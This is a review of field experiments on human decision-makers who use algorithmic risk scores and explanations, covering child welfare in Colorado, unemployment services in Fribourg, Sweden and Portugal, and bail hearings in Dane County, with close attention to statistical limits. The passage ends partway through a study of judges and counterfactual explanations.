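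Teams picked different children to investigate when they had the score. Among children they decided not to investigate, later harm was 0.06 standard deviations lower than without the score, although this result is only marginally significant. The agency had not intervened with these children, so the difference suggests that teams had become better at recognising who was safe. Investigators also found injuries in the families they visited in about 11% of cases with the score, compared with 6% without it.

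Notes from the meetings may help explain this. Teams with the score were 4.1 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody (p = 0.059) and 4.3 points more likely to use words about time, such as "new" or "prior" (p = 0.039). Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved workers the effort of piecing together a family's history, so they could think about what had changed since. The benefits were concentrated in complicated cases, which fits this explanation. The harm index fell by about 0.10 standard deviations in cases whose notes contained signs of uncertainty, about half of the total, and didn't fall in the others.

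However, word counts are only indirect evidence of what people were thinking about. Grimon and Mills also can't rule out that seeing any number, high or low, simply reminded teams to consider the family's past.

The results by race are weaker still. Only 3.6% of the children, about 170, were Black. Among children with below-median scores, teams without the tool had an investigation rate 60 percentage points higher for Black children than for other children. Teams with the tool investigated both groups at similar rates. This would be a large reduction in the disparity, but some of the groups compared contain as few as 23 Black children, and a rate of 50% among 23 children has a margin of error of about 20 points in either direction. Across all scores, the investigation rate for Black children fell by 13 points, but this estimate is also imprecise.

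Without the score, the harm index was higher for Black children, Hispanic children, girls and children from poor families. The score also reduced these gaps by an estimated 50 to 80%, but none of the reductions is statistically distinguishable from zero. Earlier versions of the paper reported a highly significant joint result, which the 2026 version attributes to an error in the use of a software command. Summaries based on those earlier versions overstate the evidence on fairness. The current results make it unlikely that the score widened the gaps by ethnicity, sex or income, but the sample is too small to say much about Black children.

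### Employment caseworkers in Fribourg

Arni and Körtner (2026), in *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment*, analyse data from the Fribourg experiment on 3,183 people who registered as unemployed between October 2013 and February 2014, and on the 86 caseworkers who advised them. The employment service wanted to find people at risk of long-term unemployment early and give them more help.

At the first meeting, the caseworker recorded her impressions of the jobseeker, such as their motivation and the quality of their applications, and her own forecast of how long they would be out of work. A statistical model also forecast the length of unemployment, using about 250 variables drawn from her impressions and administrative data. For a random half of each caseworker's clients, the screen then showed the model's forecast on a "barometer" with coloured bands.

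Caseworkers responded most to favourable forecasts. When the model predicted 90 days or less, seeing the forecast raised the chance of a second meeting within 30 days by about 6 percentage points. For people with longer forecasts, the chance fell by 1 or 2 points, which could be noise. But official guidelines recommended more frequent meetings for clients with greater difficulties, with one or two a month for most of them, compared with at least one every two months for easily employable clients. Caseworkers did not noticeably change how they used training programmes, sanctions or application requirements.

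The extra attention seems to have worked. Among people with short forecasts, the share who found a job within three months was about 7 percentage points higher when the caseworker had seen the forecast. After a year the difference was no longer clear, and later earnings were similar.

Caseworkers gave more time to people whom the model had labelled as easy cases, but many of those people did not have good prospects, because the model predicted poorly. Its forecasts explained less than 1% of the variation in how long people were unemployed, while the caseworkers' own forecasts explained 3.3%. In the comparison group, people with short forecasts were no more likely to find work within three months than people with medium ones.

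One possible reason is cream-skimming, in which staff concentrate on easy clients to get good results with little effort. Arni and Körtner test this in the comparison group, where caseworkers had only their own forecasts. These caseworkers did not meet more often with clients they expected to find work quickly, as they should have if they were cream-skimming. But this doesn't rule out cream-skimming, because caseworkers may have wanted to favour easy clients but had too little confidence in their own forecasts to act on them. A model's forecast could have given them that confidence, even though it was less accurate than theirs.

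Arni and Körtner propose an explanation based on blame. The service rated its offices on an index that gave half its weight to the number of days of benefit paid, and supervisors discussed results with caseworkers. Normally, a caseworker whose client stays unemployed can say that the case was hard. But if the model predicted 80 days, the supervisor can compare the outcome with that forecast, and a long spell looks like the caseworker's fault. A forecast of 300 days makes it easier for the caseworker to avoid blame for a long spell.

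In the simplest version of their model, the smallest effort that avoids blame is

$$e = 1 - \frac{\kappa p}{b} ,$$

where $p$ is the forecast from the algorithm, $b$ is how long the caseworker expects the client to be unemployed without extra help, and $\kappa$ is the supervisor's leniency. Effort $e$ is the fraction by which help shortens the expected spell. Take a client whom the caseworker expects to need 120 days, and a supervisor who allows exactly the predicted time ($\kappa = 1$). With a forecast of 110 days, the caseworker has to shorten the spell by a twelfth, but with a forecast of 80 days she has to shorten it by a third. With a forecast of 120 days or more, she is safe without doing anything extra.

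A fuller version of the theory allows for luck and implies that effort is most worthwhile when the benchmark is demanding but within reach. If the model predicts 80 days and the caseworker expects 300, she will probably miss the target, so she has little reason to try. Early meetings did increase most, by about 13 percentage points, when both forecasts were 90 days or less. But among clients with short algorithmic forecasts, the estimated increase was about 6 points when the caseworker expected more than 180 days and roughly zero when she expected 91 to 180, which is not the order the theory predicts. These groups are small enough that the order may be due to chance.

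Caseworkers also changed their behaviour more clearly than their beliefs. When asked for their own forecasts again about three months later, those who had seen a forecast had revised theirs only slightly more than the others had. This fits an explanation based on incentives better than one based on learning, though only 37% of cases had answers from both times, and by then caseworkers had learned a lot about the clients in other ways.

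Blame is a plausible explanation for a fairly solid finding, but it has not been tested directly. Its main weakness is that it assumes supervisors looked at the forecasts when they judged caseworkers, and the experiment did not vary whether they did. A direct test would hide the forecasts from some supervisors.

### Bail hearings in Dane County

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes the printout of the Public Safety Assessment that officials in Dane County received in even-numbered cases. It contained the scores, a recommendation based on them, and the criminal history and age used to calculate them. Officials therefore saw the inputs but not their weights. This was more than the Colorado teams received, but officials received no printout in the comparison cases, so the trial can't separate the effect of the listed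 facts from the effect of the scores.

In every case the official also had a police officer's sworn account of the incident, and sometimes heard from the defence about the defendant's job, family and time in the area. The official mainly chose between a signature bond, which is a promise to return to court, and cash bail, which the defendant has to pay to be released.

Figures from Ben-Michael and colleagues for 1,891 cases show why it is misleading to say, as some accounts of this trial do, that the judge followed the recommendation about 70% of the time.

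| Recommendation and decision | Printout withheld | Printout provided |
|---|---|---|
| Both signature bond | 54.1% | 57.3% |
| Both cash bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |
| Tool recommended cash bail, judge chose signature bond | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Tool recommended signature bond, judge chose cash bail | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| **Total agreement** | **69.9%** | **75.5%** |

The judge agreed with the recommendation 70% of the time when she had not seen it. Giving it to her raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points. The share of defendants who got cash bail hardly changed, from 25.2% to 25.6%, because the judge became stricter in some cases and more lenient in others.

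The printout did not significantly change the number of mistaken decisions, either overall or separately for white and non-white defendants. One reason may be that the advice was no better than the judge's own decisions. Ben-Michael and colleagues estimated that following the tool's recommendations in every case would have led to more needless cash bail than the judge imposed. When errors are measured by new offences, the judge does better than the tool if needless bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as wrongly releasing someone on a signature bond. At the lower ratios they tried, the comparison is inconclusive. The best rule they found for when to provide the printout restricted it to a few very high-risk cases and reduced the error rate by only about one percentage point.

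Imai and colleagues found hints in the same data that the printout made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men with high scores, without affecting racial differences. In an interim report to the county, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System*, Greiner, Halen and colleagues (2020) found that the clearest effect was on consistency. The type and amount of bail varied less between cases when the official had the printout. More uniform decisions may be fairer to defendants in similar situations, but they are not necessarily more accurate.

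All these analyses use the first year of cases with one year of follow-up. The 2025 article by Ben-Michael and colleagues covers only about 40% of the cases in the trial, and they present the results as an illustration of their method. The slightly older final report provides fuller evidence, covering cases from mid-2017 to the end of 2019 with two years of follow-up. Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024) summarise it in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*.

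The final results confirm that officials moved modestly towards the recommendations. Among defendants who scored 5 out of 6 for risk of new arrest, 45% got a signature bond when the official had the printout, compared with 58% when the official did not. But outcomes were almost the same, with a new offence in 28% of cases with the printout and 27% without. Missed hearings, days in jail and racial fairness did not differ significantly either. These results agree with Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's review, which found that risk assessments have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

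Danser and colleagues offer two reasons as their best guesses. First, the scores did not separate high-risk from low-risk people well in Dane County, where people with high failure-to-appear scores missed court only modestly more often than people with low ones. Second, bail seems to have had little effect. They estimate that only about 5% of defendants would misbehave if released on a signature bond but not if given, for example, low cash bail. If that is right, even perfect bail decisions could change the misconduct rate by only about 5 percentage points.

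It is unclear how many officials took part. Grimon and Mills write that the trial evaluated only one judge, and Ben-Michael and colleagues say that "the same human judge" decided cases with and without the printout, though elsewhere they write of "judges". Danser and colleagues refer to "Commissioners", as does the Dane County Community Justice Council's *2024 Year in Review*. Commissioners are the court officials who hold first hearings in the county, and Greiner and colleagues explain that "judge" is a generic term for such officials. Both versions could be true if one commissioner heard the first year's cases and others joined later, but none of these accounts gives a number. The trial is best read as evidence about one court and possibly one person. More cases make the estimates for that court more precise, but they can't show how much judges differ in their response to a score.

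### Overrides at the Swedish employment service

*Prediction versus Discretion* (Rambjer, 2025) uses 2022 data from the Swedish Public Employment Service to study whether caseworkers who can see an algorithm's recommendation improve on it when they override it. The algorithm predicts each jobseeker's chance of finding work and recommends either independent job search or a programme, such as coaching or vocational training. The caseworker makes the final choice after a remote meeting.

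The study was observational, but jobseekers book a time slot without knowing which caseworker they will get, and the service fills the slots unsystematically. Differences in results between caseworkers are therefore unlikely to reflect differences in their clients. Rambjer uses these differences to estimate what would have happened if caseworkers had always followed the algorithm, which requires some extrapolation because no caseworker always did.

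If the employment service wants to reserve programmes for those who need them most, it should leave people who find work easily to search alone. Rambjer estimates that the employment rate among those left to search alone would have been 1.3 percentage points higher if the algorithm, rather than caseworkers, had chosen them. Only 20% of caseworkers did better than the algorithm on this measure.

Caseworkers might have had a good reason to override the algorithm, because the person at highest risk isn't always the one who gains most from help. Say Marta has a 58% risk of long-term unemployment and a course would reduce it to 55%, while the same course would reduce another client's risk from 40% to 28%. The course would help the other client more, even though Marta's risk is higher. The Swedish algorithm predicts only the risk without help, so a caseworker with a good sense of who benefits could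 improve on it. Rambjer finds that, on average, caseworkers did not. Overall employment was lower among the clients of caseworkers who overrode the algorithm more often.

Rambjer concludes that caseworkers were probably also pursuing other aims, since bad forecasting does not seem to be the whole explanation. Caseworkers have to record a reason for certain overrides. When they sent people to search alone and gave a high chance of finding work as the reason, those people did better than a random selection would have.

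One of these may have been balance between groups. The algorithm recommended programmes to immigrants more often than their job prospects justified, and caseworkers partly corrected this imbalance by sending more native Swedes to programmes. But the caseworkers' departures from the algorithm lowered employment among natives and left it unchanged among immigrants.

### Why the results differ

A score can improve outcomes only if it is predictive and the decision it informs affects the outcome. Both conditions seem to have held in Colorado, where the score predicted harm and an investigation could protect a child. In Dane County, the scores were weak predictors and bail deterred few people. In Fribourg, extra meetings helped people find work sooner, but the forecasts were nearly worthless for choosing who should get them.

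Another possible reason is that officials have information the model lacks. The Colorado model left out the current allegation, which the team had just read aloud. Workers knew this and had practised with examples of cases where the score should not decide the matter, so it was fairly clear what they had to add. A caseworker in Fribourg had already entered her impressions of the client into the model, which makes it harder to know how much weight to give them again. But having extra information is not enough, since Dane County officials also had information the tool lacked and their decisions did not improve.

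The Colorado workers also had to reach unanimous decisions in groups, whereas the officials in the other studies decided alone. A worker who wanted to act on a high score had to persuade colleagues who had heard the same allegation. Grimon and Mills find that the tool improved equity more in larger teams, but team size wasn't random, so the larger teams may have differed in other ways.

Incentives may matter as much as any of this. Colorado workers faced no professional consequences for ignoring the score. In Fribourg, if the blame account is right, supervisors could judge caseworkers against the forecast. Two agencies could install the same model and get opposite results because their managers use its predictions differently. Officials also sometimes disregard the tool. Rambjer cites a randomised pilot of a targeting tool by Behncke and colleagues (2006) that found no significant effect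 on employment because caseworkers largely failed to follow its recommendations.

The predicted outcome also determines what an official can sensibly do with the score. Colorado's model predicted removal from home, but workers treated its score as a summary of the family's past and judged separately whether a visit would help. The PSA printout included a recommendation on the decision the official had to make, so there was little to do except agree or disagree. The sites are too few and differ in too many ways to tell which of these factors was decisive.

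These studies suggest where an explanation might help and where it might not. In Colorado, an explanation could have shown the team which part of a family's history led to a score of 18, though it might also have distracted them from the new allegation. In Fribourg, explanations might have helped caseworkers notice that the forecasts were poor, but would not have changed what supervisors rewarded. In Sweden, even a full explanation of why Marta's risk was high would not have shown her caseworker whether a course would lower it.

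## Did explanations help employment counsellors predict long-term unemployment?

One field experiment has compared officials who saw only a risk score with officials who also saw an explanation, both working on real cases. It ran at Portugal's public employment service from October 2019 to June 2020. Overall, the explanations raised counsellors' confidence slightly and made almost no difference to how well they predicted long-term unemployment. A later analysis found that explanations made predictions worse for clients the model rated high risk, especially when the explanation contradicted what counsellors seemed to believe about university graduates. Only six job centres took part, so the evidence of harm is much weaker than the published significance levels suggest.

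### What the counsellors saw

People in Portugal have to register with the employment service to receive unemployment benefit. When they do, a counsellor must rate their risk of long-term unemployment as low, medium or high. The service already had a model that produced these ratings. DSSG Fellowship's *Predicting long-term unemployment in Portugal* describes an earlier project to improve on that model, so that the service could direct support to the people who most needed it.

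For the experiment, the researchers trained a new model with XGBoost, a method that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the trees before it. The model used 95 facts, 89 about the client and six about the job centre. Nobody could work through such a model by hand, as a patient judge could with the Public Safety Assessment, so counsellors had more to learn from an explanation.

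Wan, Belo and colleagues (2024) report in *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It* that 79 counsellors at three centres saw explanations with the score, while 77 counsellors at three other centres saw only the score. The researchers randomised by centre because technical limits prevented them from randomising by counsellor. Within a centre, clients went to whichever counsellor was available.

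Every counsellor's screen had a panel showing the estimated probability that the client would be out of work for a year or more, and the resulting rating. In another panel, the counsellor kept that rating or replaced it with her own, then stated her confidence in the final rating from 1 to 5. At the three centres with explanations, a further panel, headed "main factors", listed six facts chosen by SHAP. For a high rating, these were the six that had raised the estimated risk most; for a low rating, the six that had lowered it most; and for a medium rating, three of each.

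This explanation is more one-sided than the table of Marta's score in the first section. It would have shown Marta's counsellor that her age, earlier unemployment and missing certificate raised her risk, but not that her driving licence and the local vacancies lowered it.

Counsellors in both groups attended an information session before the experiment. They also saw the old model's rating, because internal rules required it, and seeing it may have weakened the effect of anything on the new screen. Nobody told them during the experiment whether their earlier ratings had been right. The researchers collected the clients' outcomes in December 2021, 18 months after the last registrations.

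Every counsellor saw the new model's score, so the experiment measures only the added effect of the explanation. It can't show whether counsellors predict better with the score than without it.

### Slightly more confidence, about the same accuracy

In *Machine Learning Informed Decision-Making with Interpreted Model's Outputs*, Zejnilović, Lavado and colleagues (2021) found that, overall, explanations slightly increased counsellors' confidence in their final ratings but had a negligible effect on the quality of those ratings. They describe this result as contrary to theory.

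Explanations can have opposite effects in different cases, which an average can hide. Wan, Belo and Zejnilović (2022), in *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?*, looked for such differences in counsellors' confidence. They expected a counsellor to feel surer of a rating when the explanation listed facts she already considered important. This would be a form of confirmation bias, the tendency to read evidence as support for what one already thinks.

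The researchers had not asked counsellors which facts they considered important, so they inferred this from the ratings. They used LASSO, a regression method that reduces the weights of less informative facts to zero, to find the facts that best predicted a counsellor's final rating. With a strict setting, LASSO kept seven facts, including age, receipt of a welfare benefit called the social integration subsidy, and previous long-term unemployment. For each client, the researchers then counted how many of these seven were also among the six facts in the SHAP explanation. They did the same for clients at the other centres, using the explanation those counsellors would have seen.

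Their regression gives these average confidence ratings for the most extreme comparison, between clients with no shared facts and clients with at least four.

| What the counsellor saw | No shared facts | Four or more shared facts |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 3.88 | 3.73 |
| Score and explanation | 3.63 | 3.77 |
| **Added effect of the explanation** | **−0.25** | **+0.03** |

The gap between the two effects is 0.28 points, which the researchers present as evidence of confirmation bias. But most of the gap comes from a fall in confidence when the explanation listed nothing that counsellors seemed to care about. When the explanation matched their apparent beliefs, confidence was almost the same as without it. The standard errors suggest that cases with no shared facts were rare. When the researchers compared clients with four or more shared facts to those with two or fewer, the gap shrank to 0.03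 points. This fits the small average effect that Zejnilović and colleagues had reported.

The inference about counsellors' beliefs is also shaky, because they gave their final ratings after seeing the model's. A fact can predict the final rating only because it strongly affects the model's rating and the counsellor accepted that rating. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that, strictly speaking, they modelled the judgment of "algorithm + human", but they assume this is close to purely human judgment.

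They also argue that people rely on fewer facts than the model does. A LASSO regression kept 62 nonzero weights for individual counsellors, 121 for all counsellors together and 145 for the model. One fact can have a separate weight for each possible rating. However, LASSO tends to keep fewer weights when it has fewer cases to learn from, and each counsellor handled only a small share of the clients, so the low figure for individuals may reflect the amount of data as much as how counsellors think.

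A larger concern in the 2022 paper is that uneven confidence could lead to unfair decisions. If two clients have the same risk but the counsellor feels surer about one, that client might get the only training place. The experiment measured confidence but did not test whether it affected who got help.

### When an explanation contradicts a belief

*The Duet of Representations* examines accuracy rather than confidence, in cases where the explanation conflicts with the counsellor's beliefs. Suppose Marta had a university degree and the screen listed it among the six facts that raised her risk. Her counsellor, who thinks degrees help people find work, might decide the model had misjudged Marta and lower the rating, even though her age and earlier unemployment are still good reasons for concern. If the screen had shown only the rating, the counsellor might never have thought about the degree.

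Wan and colleagues propose that this happens because an explanation draws the counsellor's attention to the disputed fact and away from others, so the counsellor gives that fact too much weight. To test this, they had to find a fact on which the model and the counsellors disagreed.

The researchers began with the three centres that did not show explanations. They used one LASSO regression to find which facts about a client best predicted a high-risk rating from the model, and a separate regression to find which best predicted whether a counsellor would lower, keep or raise that rating. If counsellors regularly lowered the ratings of clients with a certain characteristic, the researchers took this as a sign that counsellors thought the characteristic reduced the risk. The table shows some of the larger weights, with a dash where the regression dropped the fact.

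| Fact about the client | Weight towards a high rating by the model | Weight towards the counsellor lowering the rating |
|---|---|---|
| Receives social integration subsidy | 1.163 | – |
| Older than 56 | 0.518 | – |
| Left last job by mutual agreement | 0.347 | – |
| College education | 0.127 | 0.464 |
| Has a personal employment plan | – | 0.196 |
| Was a student before registering | – | 0.099 |

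College education was the only factor on which the two regressions clearly conflicted. It modestly raised the model's risk rating, but it was by far the best predictor that a counsellor would lower the rating. The paper does not explain why graduates had a higher predicted risk. They may, for example, have held out longer for suitable jobs, or the model may have compared them with otherwise similar people who were easier to place.

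Wan and colleagues then took the 5,728 cases in which the model gave a high rating and estimated

$$\text{Correct} = \gamma_0 + \gamma_1 E + \gamma_2 C + \gamma_3 (E \times C) + \gamma_4 \, \text{Score} + \text{Quarter} .$$

"Correct" is 1 if the counsellor's final rating matched what happened to the client and 0 otherwise. $E$ is 1 at centres with explanations. $C$ is 1 if college education was among the six listed facts or, at centres without explanations, would have been if explanations had been shown. The last two terms adjust for the model's estimated probability and the quarter in which the client registered.

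The estimates are −0.035 for $\gamma_1$, 0.031 for $\gamma_2$ and −0.104 for $\gamma_3$. They imply the following percentage-point differences in accuracy compared with counsellors who saw only the score in cases where college education would not have been listed.

| What the counsellor saw | College education not listed | College education listed |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 0 | +3.1 |
| Score and explanation | −3.5 | −10.8 |
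| **Added effect of the explanation** | **−3.5** | **−13.9** |

Explanations were therefore associated with a loss of 3.5 points in ordinary high-risk cases and 13.9 points when they mentioned college education. An explanation can make a counsellor's final rating wrong only by changing it, so unless the clients' own outcomes differed, explanations must have changed the final ratings of at least 14 in every 100 clients in the second group.

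### Six centres, not 5,728 cases

The standard errors in *The Duet of Representations* are about as small as they would be if all 5,728 cases were independent. But the researchers assigned explanations to whole centres, so the effective sample size is the number of cases divided by the design effect.

The six centres average about 955 high-risk cases each. Nobody has published the intracluster correlation for these data, so any figure is an assumption. If it is 0.05, the value used earlier for the invented trial, the design effect is 1 + 954 × 0.05 = 48.7, and the 5,728 cases carry as much information as about 118 independent cases. If it is 0.01, they carry as much information as about 540.

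The margin of error around the loss of 3.5 points in ordinary cases is about 3 points if the cases are independent. It grows to roughly 10 points if the correlation between cases is 0.01, and 20 points if it is 0.05. With either correlation, the true effect could easily be zero or a moderate benefit. This also weakens the finding of no overall effect, because six centres are too few to rule out a fairly large benefit or harm.

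The additional loss of 10.4 points when college education was listed is somewhat more reliable. This estimate compares two kinds of client within the same centres, so anything that made all of a centre's ratings more or less accurate cancels out. But the difference between the two kinds of client may have varied from centre to centre for other reasons, for example if a large employer of graduates closed in one town. With three centres in each group, one such town could strongly affect the result, and the largest centre without explanations accounted for 62% of its group's registrations.

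Three centres out of six can be chosen in only 20 ways, so a randomisation test by centre could not give a p-value below 0.05, or 0.10 if two-sided, even if the actual choice produced the most extreme result of all 20. The 2022 paper on confidence reports results significant at the 1% level from a randomisation test, but that test drew individual cases at random instead of reassigning centres.

Wan and colleagues reply in that paper that local differences are unlikely to explain their findings, because the effect on confidence grew with the difference in shared facts, and local differences would have had to produce the same pattern. They also found no significant differences between the groups in counsellors' age, education, tenure or gender, although the number of clients per month did differ. The pattern is some evidence that local differences don't explain the result for confidence. It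 doesn't help with the result for college education, because an explanation either lists college education or doesn't, so there is no similar pattern to check.

### Did counsellors really hold the belief?

The researchers inferred one belief about graduates for a group of 77 counsellors and assumed that 79 others at different centres shared it. They did not ask the counsellors what they thought, so some of the 79 may have agreed with the model.

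Adjustments are also an imperfect guide to beliefs because a counsellor can't raise a rating that is already high. So facts that lead the model to give high ratings will tend to go with downward adjustments, even if counsellors also think those facts increase the risk. This could be part of the explanation, but it probably isn't all of it, because college education has much more weight in the counsellors' regression than in the model's.

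The earlier paper gives another reason for caution. The facts it lists as leading counsellors to give lower ratings include both college education and the social integration subsidy, which is the model's strongest sign of high risk. By that list, the subsidy should count as a second and larger conflict between counsellors' beliefs and the model, but it drops out of the later regression. Which beliefs conflict with the model therefore depends on how the researchers set up the regression.

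The two papers also classify the same situation differently. When a counsellor lowers a high rating and the explanation lists college education, the 2022 paper counts that fact towards a match because it appears both in the explanation and on the list of facts important to counsellors. The later paper counts it as a conflict because it affects the model's prediction and the counsellors' judgement in opposite ways. This difference makes it hard to combine the papers into one account of how beliefs and explanations interact.

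A survey before the experiment would have avoided most of these problems. Counsellors could have said whether they thought each fact raised or lowered the risk, and the researchers could then have identified conflicts for each person.

### The split between kept and changed ratings

Wan and colleagues report that most of the harm occurred when counsellors changed the model's rating. Adding up the coefficients of their two further regressions gives the difference between counsellors with and without explanations in each situation.

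| Final rating | College education listed? | Difference in accuracy (points) | Difference in confidence (1–5 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | no | −2.4 | −0.01 |
| Kept | yes | −7.3 | +0.17 |
| Changed | no | +2.3 | +0.10 |
| Changed | yes | −19.2 | −0.06 |

The paper interprets the pattern in confidence as polarisation, with sight of the disputed fact reassuring counsellors who stuck with the model's prediction and making those who overrode it less confident.

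These figures are harder to interpret than the earlier ones because explanations can affect which ratings counsellors change. If they do, the clients in each row are not comparable between the two groups of centres. For example, suppose a counsellor without explanations changes 20 of 100 high ratings and is right about 14 of them (70%). She keeps the other 80 and is right about 56 (also 70%). With explanations, she changes the ratings of 20 more clients, half of whom become long-term unemployed. She is now right about 24 of the 40 ratings she changed (60%) and 46 of the 60 she kept (77%). Her accuracy is lower for changed ratings and higher for kept ones, but she is right about 70 of the 100 clients either way.

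The 7.3-point drop in accuracy among kept ratings illustrates the problem. When a counsellor keeps the model's rating, her answer is the same as the model's, so an explanation cannot make it less accurate for a given client unless it also changes the help that client gets. The drop must come from differences in which ratings counsellors kept or in what later happened to those clients.

The same regression suggests that the counsellors' view of graduates had some basis beyond prejudice. In ordinary cases without explanations, the ratings that counsellors changed were about 43 points less accurate than the ones they kept. In cases where an explanation would list college education, the gap was only 16 points without explanations and about 28 points with them. Counsellors may have known which graduates would find work, and judged this less well when the screen drew attention to the degree. This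 would fit the theory about attention, but it rests on a comparison of clients whom counsellors had chosen to treat differently.

It is plausible that counsellors knew something useful, since Ernst, Mueller and Spinnewijn (2024), in *Risk scores for long-term unemployment and the assignment to job search counseling*, find that counsellors in Flanders, Belgium, appear to have valuable private information about jobseekers' prospects. Wan and colleagues accept that a conflict could improve decisions if counsellors' beliefs contained information that the model lacked, but add that an organisation can't know in advance whether it will make decisions better or worse.

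### A pandemic, and help that changes outcomes

The pandemic reached Portugal in the middle of the experiment. In *How Differential Robustness Creates Disparate Impact*, Wan, Zejnilović and Lavado (2023) examined 32,610 low and medium risk ratings from the same model. Of the clients who received these ratings, 37.5% of those who registered before the pandemic became long-term unemployed, compared with 71.3% of those who registered after it began.

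A counsellor who lowered a graduate's rating was predicting that the graduate would find work within a year. For everyone who registered during the experiment, part of that year fell in the pandemic. A sensible prediction in November 2019 could easily have proved wrong by November 2020 because employers had stopped hiring. If explanations encouraged counsellors to make more of these predictions, the pandemic would have exaggerated the harm to accuracy. In a growing economy, the same predictions might have done no harm or even improved accuracy.

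The pandemic also hit some places harder than others. The share of low and medium ratings that proved wrong rose from 38% to 78% for service workers, but only from 34% to 47% for industrial workers. Wan and colleagues attribute the difference largely to tourism. The regression on high ratings adjusts for the quarter of registration, but in the same way for every centre, so a centre in a tourist area could distort the comparison.

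Effective support can also make a correct high-risk rating look like a mistake, because the client finds work sooner. In the system described in *Algorithmic Long-Term Unemployment Risk Assessment in Use* (Zejnilović, Lavado and colleagues, 2020), the risk rating informs the help that counsellors assign. If the six listed facts helped counsellors choose better support for high-risk clients, some of the measured loss of accuracy would reflect clients who benefited from that support. There is no particular evidence that this happened. DSSG Fellowship's *Matching jobseekers with interventions to improve employment outcomes in Portugal* describes counsellors picking from a long list of options in limited time, with little knowledge of what worked for whom.

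The way an employment service allocates help can also shift long-term unemployment between groups without changing the total. *Performativity and Prospective Fairness* (2023) shows this with a toy model of a service that can offer a programme to 40% of its clients. Long-term unemployment starts at 56% for women and 44% for everyone else. Under one policy, modelled on a Flemish system, the rates become 52% and 48%, while the overall rate stays at 50%. Predictions that were accurate under the old allocation are then inaccurate for both groups.

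*The Duet of Representations* does not compare how many clients became long-term unemployed at centres with and without explanations. That comparison would still involve six centres, so it would be no more precise, but it would not count a prediction as wrong when successful help kept a client from becoming long-term unemployed.

### How the overall result and the harm fit together

The effect across all clients can be negligible despite a loss of up to 13.9 points for some, because the analysis of conflict covers only a small part of the experiment. Of the 38,338 ratings, 5,728 (about 15%) were high and the rest were low or medium.

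*The Duet of Representations* doesn't report how often the explanation listed college education, but the size of its standard errors suggests roughly a quarter of high-risk cases. On that assumption, the average loss among high-risk clients is

$$0.75 \times 3.5 + 0.25 \times 13.9 \approx 6.1 \text{ points} .$$

If explanations had no effect on the other 85% of clients, overall accuracy would fall by about 0.9 points, which most researchers would call negligible. A 1-point gain among clients with low and medium ratings would offset that loss.

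The two analyses may also have used different outcomes. Zejnilović and colleagues published theirs in 2021, while Wan and colleagues used outcomes the team collected in December 2021, so the earlier analysis may have had less complete information about who remained unemployed.

A small average effect could still matter, because the ratings are meant to identify high-risk clients. A counsellor who wrongly lowers a high-risk rating may deprive someone of help, while a mistake between low and medium may change little. But the estimate for high-risk clients is also the most vulnerable to the weaknesses of the design. The experiment gives no good reason to expect that listing six SHAP factors will make counsellors more accurate. It gives some reason to suspect that the list can do harm when it includes a fact that counsellors interpret differently, but too little evidence to estimate how much.

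### Four proposals for handling disagreement

Wan and colleagues conclude that when a counsellor and a model disagree, the counsellor needs a way to find out why, in addition to seeing which facts influenced the model. They set out four aims for systems that would make this possible.

Understanding, in their sense, means that counsellors learn how the developers trained the model and why certain patterns might exist, such as the higher predicted risk for graduates. Reciprocity means that the system also takes account of what counsellors believe. The model in Fribourg did this to some extent by using caseworkers' impressions as inputs, but that experiment did not test whether this helped. Negotiability would let counsellors compare their arguments, evidence and degree of confidence with the model's before settling on a rating. The last aim is a shared reality, in which counsellors find out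 where they and the model have each been wrong.

In 2022, Wan and colleagues recommended training officials in a model's general workings and weaknesses, and explicitly discouraging them from reading explanations as causes. They also wanted agencies to audit both the model and the decisions that follow from its predictions, including how confidence affects those decisions.

No field experiment with employment counsellors appears to have tested any of the four aims, and nobody seems to have repeated the original experiment. Belo is now leading another randomised trial with the Portuguese service, but it does not vary explanations. Fundación la Caixa's *SKILLBRIDGE* (2026) describes it as a test of whether training the long-term unemployed in skills close to those they already have helps them find work.

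Feedback would probably be the easiest of the four to test, since the service already records who finds a job. An agency could send counsellors at randomly chosen offices a regular summary of how accurate their past ratings and the model's had been. The results would arrive at least a year after the ratings, and counsellors would need to know which clients had received help. Otherwise, a counsellor who correctly rated Marta high risk and then found her a course that helped her find work would conclude from the summary that the rating had been wrong.

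## What did judges do with counterfactual explanations?

In a 2022 study by Yacoby and colleagues, eight sitting judges in two US states decided invented cases with the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a much simpler tool than the Portuguese counsellors' model, which nobody could work through by hand. The judges then saw counterfactual explanations instead of the feature attributions shown to the counsellors. These explanations described how small changes to the defendant's record would have altered the PSA's recommendation. At first the judges mistook the hypothetical changes for facts about the defendant. After the researchers corrected them, the judges ignored the explanations and kept to their original decisions.

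### What the judges saw

All eight judges worked in districts that use the PSA, so only the explanations were new to them. They had been judges for 3 to 26.5 years, with an average of 16.4. The researchers first interviewed four judges from a state in the Mountain region, and later four from a state in the Southwest. Each judge thought aloud while working through cases on a video call that lasted about an hour. The judges completed an average of 4.4 cases each.

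Yacoby and colleagues based the cases on 500 real ones from a county in Iowa. They kept only men charged with non-violent offences and made up their names, races and dates of birth. Two defendants differed only in name and race, but the researchers don't report how the judges' decisions on the two compared. With so few judges, the comparison would have shown little.

A computer generated the counterfactuals by going through the possible combinations of the PSA's nine factors. It kept every combination that differed from the defendant's record in one factor, contained no contradictions and led to a different recommendation. Judges therefore saw all of these, whereas the usual formula returns only the closest one. The explanations covered the whole path from the defendant's record to the recommendation, including the local grid that converts scores into supervision levels.

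Every judge saw the following example in the tutorial. Jay McGrath, an invented defendant, is charged with public intoxication. He has missed at least two court dates in the past two years and has previously received a sentence of incarceration. Recommendations run from A, release without conditions, to F, no release. McGrath gets a D, which means release with a face-to-face meeting every two weeks and some monitoring. The explanation lists four changes:

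| If McGrath's record had shown | The recommendation would have been |
|---|---|
| only one missed court date in the past two years | B: a phone call every month |
| no earlier sentence to incarceration | C: a face-to-face meeting every month |
| an age of 21 or 22 | E: electronic monitoring or home detention |
| another charge pending at the time of the offence | F: no release |

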